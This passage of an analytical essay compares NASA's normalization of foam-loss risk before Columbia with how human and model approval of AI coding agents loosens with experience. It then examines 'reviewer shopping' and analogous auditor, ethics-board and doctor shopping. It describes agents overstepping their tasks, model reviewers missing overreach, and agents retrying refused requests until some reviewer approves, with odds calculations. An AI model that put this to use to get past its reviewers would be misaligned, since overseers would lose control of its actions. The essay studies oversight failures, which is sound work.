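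Five of the seven ramp foam losses were on Columbia. The Board attributes this to better camera coverage, since Columbia's ramp appeared in images from 26 of its 28 flights. Coverage can explain only part of the difference, because among flights with images, Columbia lost ramp foam on five of 26 and the other orbiters on two of 47. With so few losses, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

### The case for flying STS-113

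On October 7, 2002, a 240-cubic-inch piece of the left ramp broke off during the launch of STS-112 and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, as the control board had done for every earlier ramp loss it knew about. The board, chaired by shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore, instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix.

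An anomaly had to be resolved before the next launch, but an action could have a later deadline. The control board set the action's deadline for December 5, after the planned November 10 launch of STS-113, and later moved it until after STS-107. NASA was under pressure to finish a major stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and a long delay to STS-113 would have put that date at risk.

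On October 31, the tank project presented its case for flying STS-113. It stated on one slide that foam loss had never been a "Safety of Flight" issue. This described how reviewers had classified foam loss and did not address the damage foam could do to a wing. The project also stated that the ramp's design had not changed over the last 60 tanks, which was false. It described the chance of another loss as unchanged, which was no reassurance because a ramp had lost foam three weeks earlier.

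The headquarters safety office added an estimate that there was a 99% chance of no foam loss from the same area. It counted only the 61 flights since the last known loss before STS-112, which excluded three earlier losses. It also included the right ramp and treated flights without pictures as flights without losses. The estimate presumably came from one loss among 122 ramps, or 0.8%. At the Board's rate of about 10% per flight, the chance of losing ramp foam on at least one of the next two missions was 19%, compared with 2% using the safety office's figure.

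The head of the safety office questioned the rationale, and after discussion the reviewers changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". The new label was stricter, but neither STS-113 nor STS-107 received a modified tank.

STS-113 flew at night, and nobody obtained pictures that could show whether it had shed foam. Its safe return therefore revealed little about the ramp. The review documents for STS-107 did not discuss the STS-112 loss, because the rules required them to cover open anomalies but not open actions.

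### How a label can hide a trend

Before Columbia's last launch there had been six ramp losses, the most recent only three months earlier. A search of NASA's problem database just before the launch could have found three of them, the latest in June 1992. The database included only those foam strikes that reviewers had declared in-flight anomalies. Two of the missing losses had gone unnoticed, and reviewers had not declared the third an anomaly. Anyone reading the search result might have concluded that NASA had solved the problem a decade earlier.

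In a database like this, fewer entries can mean less damage or reviewers who have become more tolerant of it. If NASA had stopped treating foam as an anomaly altogether, its records would have shown no foam anomalies. A company that logged only the invoices a reviewer considered unusual would have the same problem, because the $1,040 cleaning bill would no longer appear in the log once the clerk had permitted it.

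The label also changed how reviewers interpreted harmless foam losses. Under the original standard, each loss was a failure of the tank. Once reviewers regarded foam loss as routine, they treated each safe landing after a loss as evidence that foam was safe. The October slides cited 112 flights without serious damage from foam, but NASA then knew of only four flights that had lost foam from the ramp. At the usual 95% confidence level, four harmless losses are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 53% per loss.

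NASA introduced the in-family category as a reform after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention. This was a sensible aim in a programme with thousands of open items. But faults become familiar by recurring, so those that recurred most often received the least attention.

The Board blames NASA for failing to analyse the trend in foam losses, but it also describes the overall level of shedding as relatively constant over the shuttle's lifetime. A chart of the damage might therefore have shown some bad flights but no steady rise. The reviewers' rulings changed more clearly, from requiring an answer before the next flight to allowing two flights before an answer was due. To find that trend, NASA would have had to chart the rulings as well as the damage and compare both with the no-debris requirement.

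### Columbia in orbit

The day after Columbia's launch, photo analysts found that foam had hit the left wing. The strike was larger than any they had seen, and a contractor classed it as out-of-family. Spaceflight Now lists three separate requests for pictures of the orbiter in space, none of which managers pursued. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, looked up the rationale for flying STS-113 and called it "lousy" in an email, but she kept describing foam as a maintenance matter.

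A staff change had weakened the damage assessment. Boeing had recently moved responsibility for Crater, a program that predicts tile damage, from California to Houston. According to an October 2002 risk assessment, such transfers would increase the risk to missions through 2003 because few experienced engineers were willing to move. STS-107 was the first flight for which the Houston engineers ran the analysis without their predecessors' guidance.

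The foam was 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed to model. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile's thickness, but the engineers judged that the tile's dense lower layer would stop the foam. Nobody asked the California team for help. After the accident, investigators fired foam at wing panels, and one test made a 16-by-17-inch hole.

### The two accidents compared

Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, heard "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia.

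| | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers compared | new ring damage with the worst earlier damage and a calculated limit | new foam loss with earlier losses that had done no serious harm |
| Who held the history | the booster project and Thiokol | nobody in full, since it was spread over several offices and databases |
| Who could stop the flights | Mulloy, and senior managers who had not heard of his launch constraint | Dittemore's control board and the readiness reviewers |
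| What counted as new information | measurements linking cold to seal failure, which engineers lacked | proof that the strike endangered the orbiter, which required the pictures managers had declined to seek |

In both cases, engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe, although the usual rule required proof that it was safe. Reviewers had also dismissed earlier warnings, the cold before 51-C and the size of the foam strike on STS-112, as unlikely to recur.

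The O-ring reviewers at least had tests of how much erosion a ring could survive. NASA had never tested what a piece of ramp foam would do to the front edge of a wing, so it could base a limit only on the record of safe landings.

Engineers also wrote far fewer worried memos about foam than booster engineers had written about the O-rings before Challenger. A manager who searched the files for dissent in 2002 would have found almost none about foam, though a search in 1985 would have turned up plenty about the O-rings. Vaughan suggests that foam drew so little dissent because NASA had treated tile damage as a maintenance cost since the design stage.

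Safety staff were absent from the teleconference the night before Challenger's launch. They attended the Columbia meetings but mostly listened and agreed. As a remedy, the Board recommended an independent authority over waivers.

The Board overstates one parallel between the O-rings and the foam when it says NASA downgraded the booster joint from Criticality 1 to 1R. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA changed the rating from 1R to the stricter 1 in 1982, and the old 1R label remained in the paperwork. Reviewers disregarded this stricter rating for the O-rings, whereas NASA later relaxed its formal ruling on foam.

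The comparison also doesn't independently support Vaughan's theory, because she lists the Board's chapter on the two accidents among her own publications. But the flight records used in the comparison don't depend on her theory. They show the same kind of acceptance recurring 17 years later under different managers, so replacing the people responsible had not been enough to prevent it.

### The charge of hindsight

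In October 2002, foam was one of thousands of problems NASA had accepted, and it had never caused the loss of an orbiter. It is easy to single out now that the accident has shown it mattered. Nobody has counted the anomalies that NASA accepted in the same way and that never hurt anyone. The agency did stop launches for faults that could obviously lead to disaster, such as cracked metal balls in a strut assembly.

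Even a careful calculation might have reassured reviewers. In 1990 the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated the chance of losing an orbiter to tile failure at about one in 1,000 per mission, and they attributed 40% of that risk to debris. But their study concerned tiles, and the fatal damage to Columbia was to a different material on the wing's front edge.

The Board tried to answer the objection by reconstructing how each decision looked at the time. It disagreed with Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette, because a player knows he may die and NASA's managers did not think they were taking such a risk. Vaughan adds that hindsight draws attention away from the mistakes the post-Challenger reforms may have prevented.

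Reviewers may have had no way to foresee the disaster, but they had enough information to see that the October rationale for flying was poor. Anyone at the review could have checked whether the ramp's design had changed, or asked why the 99% estimate left out three known losses. The requirement that the tank shed no debris was still in force. Ham called the rationale "lousy" while Columbia was in orbit, when she still believed it would land safely.

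The earlier rulings are harder to fault. In 1990 engineers plausibly attributed the ramp loss to gas trapped under the foam, and vent holes were a plausible remedy. Only experiments done after the accident cast serious doubt on that explanation.

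## How approval of AI agents has changed with experience

NASA reviewed the shuttle several times a year, and its standards took years to loosen. A developer supervising a coding agent may approve or reject dozens or hundreds of actions in a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so habits can form within weeks. The software that prompts for each decision can also record it, which has let researchers measure how approval changes with experience.

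### What each reviewer can see

A *permission prompt* stops an agent before a single action, such as running a command, until the user allows it. In *code review*, an agent submits a finished set of changes, called a *pull request*, and a developer approves it, requests changes or only comments. A *model reviewer* approves or blocks actions in the user's place. In an *audit*, somebody reads the agent's output and logs afterwards to work out what it did.

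| Form of review | What the reviewer rules on | What else the reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | one action | whatever the user remembers of the session |
| Code review | one pull request | earlier changes to the project, if the reviewer looks them up |
| Model reviewer in Claude Code | one action | the user's messages and the agent's actions in that session |
| Audit | a finished task or a longer period | the whole sequence, as far as anybody kept a record |

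Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the model reviewing its coding agent, Claude Code, does not receive the agent's explanations, because the agent might talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The reviewer therefore works from the sequence of actions within a single session. Only an audit could cover a long enough period to show a change as slow as the one in the invoice example.

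*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found six that can run without any human involvement once a company has set them up. Twelve offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

The most detailed study of how human reviewers change uses data from GitHub, a website where developers publish and review code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined pull requests that AI agents submitted to fairly popular projects over seven months of 2025. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests, and who together wrote 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 each.

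The researchers split each person's reviews into an early half and a late half. They also divided the reviews into tenths by experience, from a reviewer's first reviews to their latest.

| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, by halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Approval rate, first and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requests for changes, first and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines per review, first and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
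| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Median hours from submission to review, by halves | 3.9 | 13.5 |

More than half of the reviews were comments that neither approved the code nor asked for changes, so an approval rate of 30% doesn't mean that reviewers refused the other 70%. (The paper also gives 11.2% and 5.6% as the rates of change requests for the two halves, but its breakdown by tenths implies something nearer 9% and 7%.)

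Approval still rose from 30.5% to 36.6% when Yu and colleagues averaged over reviewers instead of reviews, so a few very active people did not produce the rise. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% did not change.

Approval rates rose for agents' pull requests but fell for human-written ones. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects, and 728 people had reviewed both kinds. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agent requests and 37.8% of human ones. By June, the human rate had fallen to 29.1%, and the agent rate was about ten points higher. The comparison uses monthly totals because only 26 people had reviewed enough agent code in both periods to track individually.

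### Trust, workload or habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good results that they could trust the code. They may have approved code to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have stopped inspecting the code closely after many uneventful reviews (*habituation*).

Yu and colleagues favour habituation, probably made worse by workload, as the explanation for rising approval rates. Their main reason is that reviewers whose rates rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with stable rates wrote about as many as before. They argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents more would have approved more often but inspected the code just as thoroughly.

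A drop in comments is weak evidence that reviewers are inspecting code less carefully, because they mostly comment when they find something to question. If the code improved, a reviewer who read every line as carefully as before would approve more of it and comment less.

The longer delays are also hard to interpret, because they are measured from when the agent submits the code. A 13.5-hour delay could be 13 hours in a queue and half an hour of careful reading, or 13.4 hours in a queue and a glance. A backlog would explain the wait, but Yu and colleagues found no reliable link between how long a request waited and whether the reviewer approved it.

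Better code remains a possible explanation for the rise in agents' approval. The study had no measure of code quality, and the makers of all four agents with enough data for a separate analysis updated them during 2025. Comparing agents with people doesn't rule this out, since better agents would produce the same gap. The gap could also reflect a change in the work agents were given. If developers increasingly gave agents the straightforward jobs and kept the harder ones, approval would rise for agents and fall for people. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, but a ten-line change can be trivial or very difficult.

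Two of the checks count against better code as the explanation for rising approval. Approval rose with the number of reviews for 65% of reviewers, but with the calendar date for only 46%. If the agents had steadily improved, approval should have risen with the date for more reviewers. However, each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate with only 17 reviews.

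The other check covered people who had reviewed several agents. Their approval rose by 9 to 10 points for each of Codex, Copilot and Devin, which suggests that the reviewers changed, but competing products could also have improved at the same time. Among repeat reviewers as a whole, only Copilot's rise of 9.1 points was clearly distinguishable from chance.

Experienced reviewers in the study approved more agent code and commented on it less. This doesn't establish that they ruled more leniently, because open-source projects seldom have a written limit comparable to the $1,000 in the finance policy, and nobody went back to check which approvals were mistakes.

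Yu and colleagues recommend three precautions:

- rotation, so that no one person reviews too large a share of an agent's code
- "streak audits", in which someone takes a second look when one reviewer has approved many requests in a row
- dashboards that show reviewers how their approval rate has changed, alongside defects found later

The dashboard would supply the measurement missing from the study. Rotating reviewers makes sense if the experienced ones have become careless, but if they have learned which code to trust, rotation replaces them with people who haven't. The older evidence from auditors and inspectors doesn't settle whether experience makes reviewers careless or more discerning either.

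### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic has measured a similar change among Claude Code users. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

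Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, auto-approval is not evidence of a lower standard, because users still check the agent's work, but during each action instead of before it.

Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough help to continue alone. Interrupting is also a poor substitute for refusing approval when an action takes a second and can't be undone.

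Some of the rise in auto-approval may not reflect growing trust. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic notes that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may just be adjusting the settings to suit themselves. People who dislike the product also drop out long before their 750th session, which leaves the more trusting ones among the experienced users.

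People oversaw a smaller share of the agent's actions on complex tasks than on simple ones. Across the tools that other companies connect to Claude, people had some oversight of 87% of actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. The product, its users and the mix of prompts all changed in between, so the increase isn't evidence that users' standards loosened. Most commands are routine and deserve approval, so the 97% rate doesn't prove that people are careless either.

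Measuring how much reviewers miss requires giving them requests they should refuse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends doing this regularly, using faulty proposals that the system intercepts before they cause harm. If reviewers approve these proposals as a formality, an agent officially under human control is in practice more independent than its owner claims.

In a test reported by Anthropic, an outside firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An AI model reviewing the same commands blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed level.

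This is better evidence of declining scrutiny than the GitHub study, because the right answer was known and did not change. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published the result when it announced its model reviewer as the default.

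People were considerably more alert in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who ruled on each action themselves approved 40.3% of the prompts in which the agent overstepped its task. Those who had written a permission policy beforehand approved 66.8% of the overreaching prompts they still received. In the initial sample, the written policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than action-by-action approval.

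One possible reason is that people who had written a policy assumed it had already dealt with anything dangerous, though the approval rates alone can't confirm this. The rates suggest that replacing many small decisions with a general rule can weaken protection, even though it spares people the repetition.

Users of Claude Code often replace individual approvals with standing rules. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that allowed some kind of command without a prompt. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules such as one permitting any Python script. A Python rule is hardly narrower, since a script can contain almost any command. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

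A standing rule stays in force after the request that prompted it, as the clerk's $1,200 permission did. Later actions covered by the rule no longer prompt the user, so they leave no ruling on record, much as accepted foam losses disappeared from NASA's anomaly database. Someone who refuses 3% of prompts could be strict about everything except the thousands of actions that no longer trigger one. The broadest rules don't apply while Anthropic's model reviewer is on, but they remain in the settings and take effect again when the user switches the reviewer off.

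### Whether human approval must decay

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, predicts that people asked to approve or reject an AI agent's actions will start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*). He compares them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms.

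Amazon's alternative is to give each agent its own identity, record whom it acts for, and hold the person who deployed it responsible for the result. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of privileges. Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, has likewise described a move towards security work led by AI and overseen by people. Both companies sell AI agents, and customers will buy more if they don't have to approve every step.

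Brandwine calls the nurses' lapse normalization of deviance, but it differs from what happened at NASA. A nurse who has stopped noticing alarms still believes an emergency needs a response. NASA's reviewers noticed the ring damage, discussed it and came to believe it was acceptable. Rotation is therefore a better remedy for the nurses' problem than for NASA's.

Passi and Singh disagree that people are the weak point. From fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they conclude that supervisors fail when they don't know what the agent can do, can't see what it is doing, lack the means to control it, or find out too late. A pause button doesn't help a supervisor who can't tell when to press it. They think people will always have to oversee agents, because even better agents will sometimes fail, though less often. They agree with Brandwine that a reliable agent makes its supervisor complacent.

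Anthropic's own figures lend this view some support. Users who reject only 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan gives them an approach to judge, while a prompt may show a line of code that means little out of context. The figures are not conclusive, since people can reject a safe plan because they prefer another way of doing the job.

Better permission questions wouldn't prevent every surprise, even for users who consider them carefully. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within the workspace they were allowed to use but did more than anyone had asked.

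### Model reviewers as a rotating panel

If each call to a model reviewer counts as a new reviewer, a company that uses a model for review has a rotating panel of reviewers. The reviewers are very similar, and changing the model or its instructions replaces all of them at once.

Anthropic reported that, in an early version of its panel, the model reviewer let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the company's agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented, sometimes because a similar action had been approved earlier in the session. The contractor made the same mistake in July, but the model reviewer made it within a single session, with the earlier ruling available to it.

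The system's two-stage design also makes approval more likely. A fast first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check re-examines only those, so it can turn a refusal into an approval but never the reverse. The second check cut the share of harmless actions that the system blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions that it missed from 6.6% to 17%. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a usable product, but an organisation that lets people appeal refusals and never rechecks approvals has the same bias towards approval.

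Revising a reviewer can make some of its rulings worse even when it improves them on average. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's system and then retested a strengthened version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

More detailed measurements exist for *model judges*, which grade other models' answers. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same two answers to each of 500 coding and mathematics questions more than once, each time picking a winner or declaring a tie. The outcomes varied even though Yorke used a fixed version of the model and set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

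| What changed | Questions with a different outcome | Change in average score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only a repeat run | 21.2% | about 1 point |
| Instructions that put accuracy first | 26.9% | 0.5 |
| Verdict without written reasoning | 41.6% | 4.1 |
| Accuracy first, without written reasoning | 46.6% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of GPT-4.1 | 35.0% | 4.0 |

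Most changes in outcome don't show up in the average because they largely cancel out. Between the first two identical runs, 105 questions changed outcome, 56 in favour of one set of answers and 49 in favour of the other. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini is the most troubling case for anyone who supervises a panel of models. More than a third of the outcomes changed, about twice as many as in a repeat run of GPT-4.1, but the average barely moved. A company that checked only whether its new reviewer approved as often as the old one could miss this.

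Other judges are much steadier. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four of them ten times each on the same answers. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% or more. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with the next version, Sonnet 4.6, reversed the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs in a ranking of ten models. Ayyagari couldn't carry out a planned comparison of two Gemini Pro versions because the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. Customers can lose access to a model in the same way, so replacing a model reviewer isn't always their decision.

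The verdicts that change are mostly close calls. In Yorke's repeat runs, 43.4% of outcomes changed where the judge had seen no difference between the answers, compared with about 5% where it had a strong preference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same with a task closer to approval, deciding whether an answer meets a set criterion. One system changed its verdict only where it had put the probability of a pass between 40% and 60%. Another model, Luna, gave the same verdict both times on 71 of 82 items.

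Even random variation can loosen a standard when only approvals become precedents. If a model sometimes approves the $1,900 invoice and sometimes rejects it, one approval is enough to raise the limit.

These judges compared or graded answers, and none decided what an agent could do. The rates don't carry over directly, because a request to delete a database may be easier to judge consistently than which of two essays is better. There is still no measurement from ordinary use comparing how often a model that approves agents' actions and its newer replacement let through the same borderline requests.

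### No record of one agent under many reviewers

None of these studies follows one agent through a succession of reviewers. Yu and colleagues followed people who each reviewed code from many projects. Anthropic grouped users by experience, and each of its testers completed a single session. The studies of model judges replaced the judge but did not pass on the old judge's permissions or precedents. These studies provide evidence about how reviewers behave, but drift across reviewers also depends on what each reviewer leaves to the next.

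Sorting the GitHub data by project instead of by reviewer might answer part of the question. Yu and colleagues found that people started at an approval rate of about 28%, but did not report whether those who began in June started at the same rate as those who began in January. If newcomers always started near 28%, replacing reviewers would be undoing the rise, whereas newcomers who started close to the rate their predecessors had reached would be picking up a looser standard from the project.

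Any such study would have to account for how much reviewers differ to begin with. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 53% of developers said they gave agents high autonomy in testing, compared with 39% in security work, but autonomy varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. If a cautious developer hands an agent to a relaxed one, supervision can loosen immediately even though neither developer's standards have changed.

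## Reviewer shopping: asking again until someone approves

If the clerk refused one-off orders in May and the contractor, unaware of this, approved them in July, the company's answer changed without either reviewer changing their mind. *Reviewer shopping* means taking a refused request to other reviewers until one approves it.

Despite its name, reviewer shopping can happen without anyone intending to find a lenient reviewer. The agent may have asked again in July only because another order came in. Approval software that sends each request to whoever is on duty can supply a new reviewer without anyone choosing one. Training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks probably also makes it persistent, so it may retry after a refusal as it would after a failed download.

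### How repeated requests add up

If each reviewer independently has probability p of wrongly approving a request that breaks the original standard, the probability that at least one of k reviewers approves it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 0.1, the chance of approval is 41% after five attempts and 65% after ten. When p is 0.01, the chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. A person would probably give up before then, but an agent might keep asking.

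Some reviewers are stricter than others, so the outcome depends on who reviews the request. Suppose half of them never wrongly approve it and the other half do so 20% of the time, so the average is still 10%.

| Who hears the request | Chance of a wrong approval |
|---|---|
| One random reviewer, once | 10% |
| One random reviewer, who hears all five attempts | 34% |
| A new random reviewer for each of five attempts | 41% |
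| Lenient reviewers chosen by the requester, five attempts | 67% |

Keeping the request with one reviewer helps less than one might expect. Half the time that reviewer is strict, and all five attempts fail. Otherwise the reviewer is lenient, and at least one of five attempts succeeds 67% of the time, so the overall approval rate is 34%. A requester who can choose a lenient reviewer gets approval about twice as often, and may learn which reviewers are lenient by dealing with them.

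These figures assume that the rulings are independent, meaning that no ruling is affected by earlier ones or by a mistake the reviewers share. If every reviewer misreads the request in the same way, asking five gives the same result as asking one. Model reviewers can share such mistakes, though their rulings also vary between identical runs. Repetition can also wear a reviewer down, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula implies. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of the practitioners who answered questions about permission requests said they had become less careful with them over time.

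### How shopping feeds drift

If the agent had to ask five reviewers to get a permission, four of them refused, but the list of permissions shows only the approval.

The lost refusals would have been strong evidence for the next reviewer. Suppose a request has a 50% chance of being acceptable, and each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of acceptable requests and wrongly approves 10% of unacceptable ones. Someone who knows only that one reviewer approved the request should put the odds at 9 to 1 that it is acceptable, but someone who also knows that four others independently refused it should put the odds at 729 to 1 that it isn't.

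Shopping also speeds up the one-way drift that occurs when only lenient errors become precedents. With honest reviewers who typically err by $10, that drift raised the payment limit by about $400 over a hundred rulings. If the agent instead puts each request to five such reviewers and keeps the most generous answer, the expected rise over a hundred requests is nearly $1,200. The limit rises faster, even though the reviewers are no more lenient than before, because each new baseline comes from whichever of the five made the largest lenient error.

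### How much reviewers disagree

Reviewer shopping works only if reviewers would rule differently on the same request. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested this in 2021 by sending a random 10% of submitted papers to two separate committees, neither of which knew the other existed. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees reached different decisions on 203 (23%) of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out. Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%.

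About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. A paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other, which is the figure that matters for reviewer shopping. In an earlier version of the experiment, in 2014, that chance was 17.5%.

The conference sent some papers to two committees and accepted them if either committee wanted them, unless someone found a fatal flaw. That rule added 92 papers and raised the acceptance rate among these duplicated papers from about 23% to 34%. Authors seem to have valued the second chance, since the withdrawal rate after the first reviews came out was 45% higher for ordinary papers than for duplicated ones.

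Many of the disagreements were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded cases where a committee had said its own decision could go the other way, disagreement fell to 16%. But for 24 papers, the committees reached opposite conclusions even though each was unanimous.

The committees agreed even less about which papers needed an ethics review. One flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Most papers flagged by one committee would therefore have avoided a flag if only the other had reviewed them.

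None of these percentages can serve as p in the formula. A conference has no written limit that settles which committee was right, and the 14.9% is an average over hopeless papers and borderline ones. Review by five more committees would do little to improve a hopeless paper's chance of acceptance but could well get a borderline one accepted.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had three language models judge the risk of 125 actions that a coding agent might take. One played a cautious reviewer, one a pragmatic reviewer and one a reviewer strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement; on a similar scale, the two NeurIPS committees score roughly 0.35. Because the models were told to play different roles, some of their disagreement came from their instructions. The result shows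 that reviewers with different attitudes to risk can split over ordinary agent actions, but it doesn't measure how often human reviewers do.

Survey answers suggest that people's attitudes vary at least as widely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 20.6% of respondents said they approve permission requests by default, while 22.4% said they want the agent to ask every time. If someone in the second group turns down an agent's request, the agent has a good chance of getting approval by asking someone in the first group.

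### Companies that change their auditor

An auditor's report can warn investors that a company may not survive. Such a warning can lower the share price and make it harder to raise money, so managers who expect one have a motive to replace the auditor. Accountants call replacing an auditor for this reason *opinion shopping*.

Early American studies concluded that switching auditors to get a better report didn't work. They compared the old auditor's last report with the new auditor's first one and found no general improvement. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, instead used British data to estimate how likely each company was to receive an unfavourable report if it kept its auditor and how likely if it switched. Companies tended to choose whichever option made an unfavourable report less likely.

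The United States had stricter rules. A company that changed its auditor had to report this promptly to the Securities and Exchange Commission, along with any disagreements or unfavourable opinions from the previous two years. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) still found the same pattern there, and attributed 142 of 828 auditor dismissals between 1996 and 1998, or 17%, to opinion shopping. In those cases, switching cut the estimated chance of an unfavourable report by 18 percentage points on average. In the other dismissals, switching raised the chance by about two points, so studies that combined all dismissals had missed the effect.

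The 17% comes from a statistical model, not from evidence of managers' motives. Lennox counted a dismissal as shopping whenever the model predicted a better report from a new auditor, so some of the 142 companies may have switched only to save on fees. The timing does suggest that many were shopping deliberately. The 142 companies dismissed their auditors an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for other dismissals. That late in the year, managers would have had a better idea of what the old auditor was going to write, and the new one would have had less time to find problems.

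Later research suggests that opinion shopping continued in the United States after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on auditors. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes data on more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012, which indicated that these companies could still find an audit firm less likely to raise concerns.

It can also matter whether the new reviewer comes from the same firm as the old one. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that Spanish companies shopped successfully by changing audit firm, but found no sign that they did so by changing the partner in charge within a firm. An earlier study of Chinese companies found successful shopping between partners. One possible reason for the Spanish result is that partners in the same firm share files and standards,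 so a second partner is less independent of the first than a partner at another firm would be.

A more favorable ruling after a switch can also be more accurate. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* reports on companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm and then received more favorable opinions about their chances of survival. The researchers concluded that the moves served more to bring out better information than to hide bad news, since clients tended to choose larger offices with relevant expertise.

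### Ethics boards and doctors

In the United States, an *institutional review board* must approve medical research on people before it begins. In 1998, government inspectors reported "a few situations" in which researchers or sponsors unhappy with one board had switched to another without telling the new board about the first. The inspectors recommended that applicants disclose earlier reviews, and in March 2002 the FDA asked for comments on requiring this.

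FDA received 55 comments on a possible rule about shopping between review boards. Most came from people who had little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping and didn't consider it a significant problem. Many worried about the work of passing information between boards, especially in studies at many sites, and about delays while boards waited for one another. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006) withdrew the idea, concluding that shopping either did not happen or was not serious enough to justify a rule.

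That conclusion was weaker than it sounds. The inspectors' complaint was that the second board didn't know about the first, and a board can't report first-hand on something it doesn't know about. The FDA had asked how often ethics-board shopping occurred, but nobody had records that showed this, and the frequency remains unknown. Still, the inspectors had offered only anecdotes, and the federal office that protects research subjects also saw no reason to think the practice was regular.

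American states built a shared record to detect *doctor shopping*, in which a patient gets the same drug from several doctors who don't know about each other. Their prescription drug monitoring programmes let a doctor look up which opioids and other controlled drugs a patient has already received. According to NBER's *Do Drug Monitoring Programs Reduce the Misuse of Opioids?*, only a small share of doctors and other providers looked patients up in the early systems.

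Some states then made the check compulsory in certain circumstances, which let researchers compare compulsory and voluntary programmes. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018) studied patients in the drug plan of Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. Compulsory checks significantly reduced signs of misuse, including the use of several doctors, while programmes that only made the record available had no effect.

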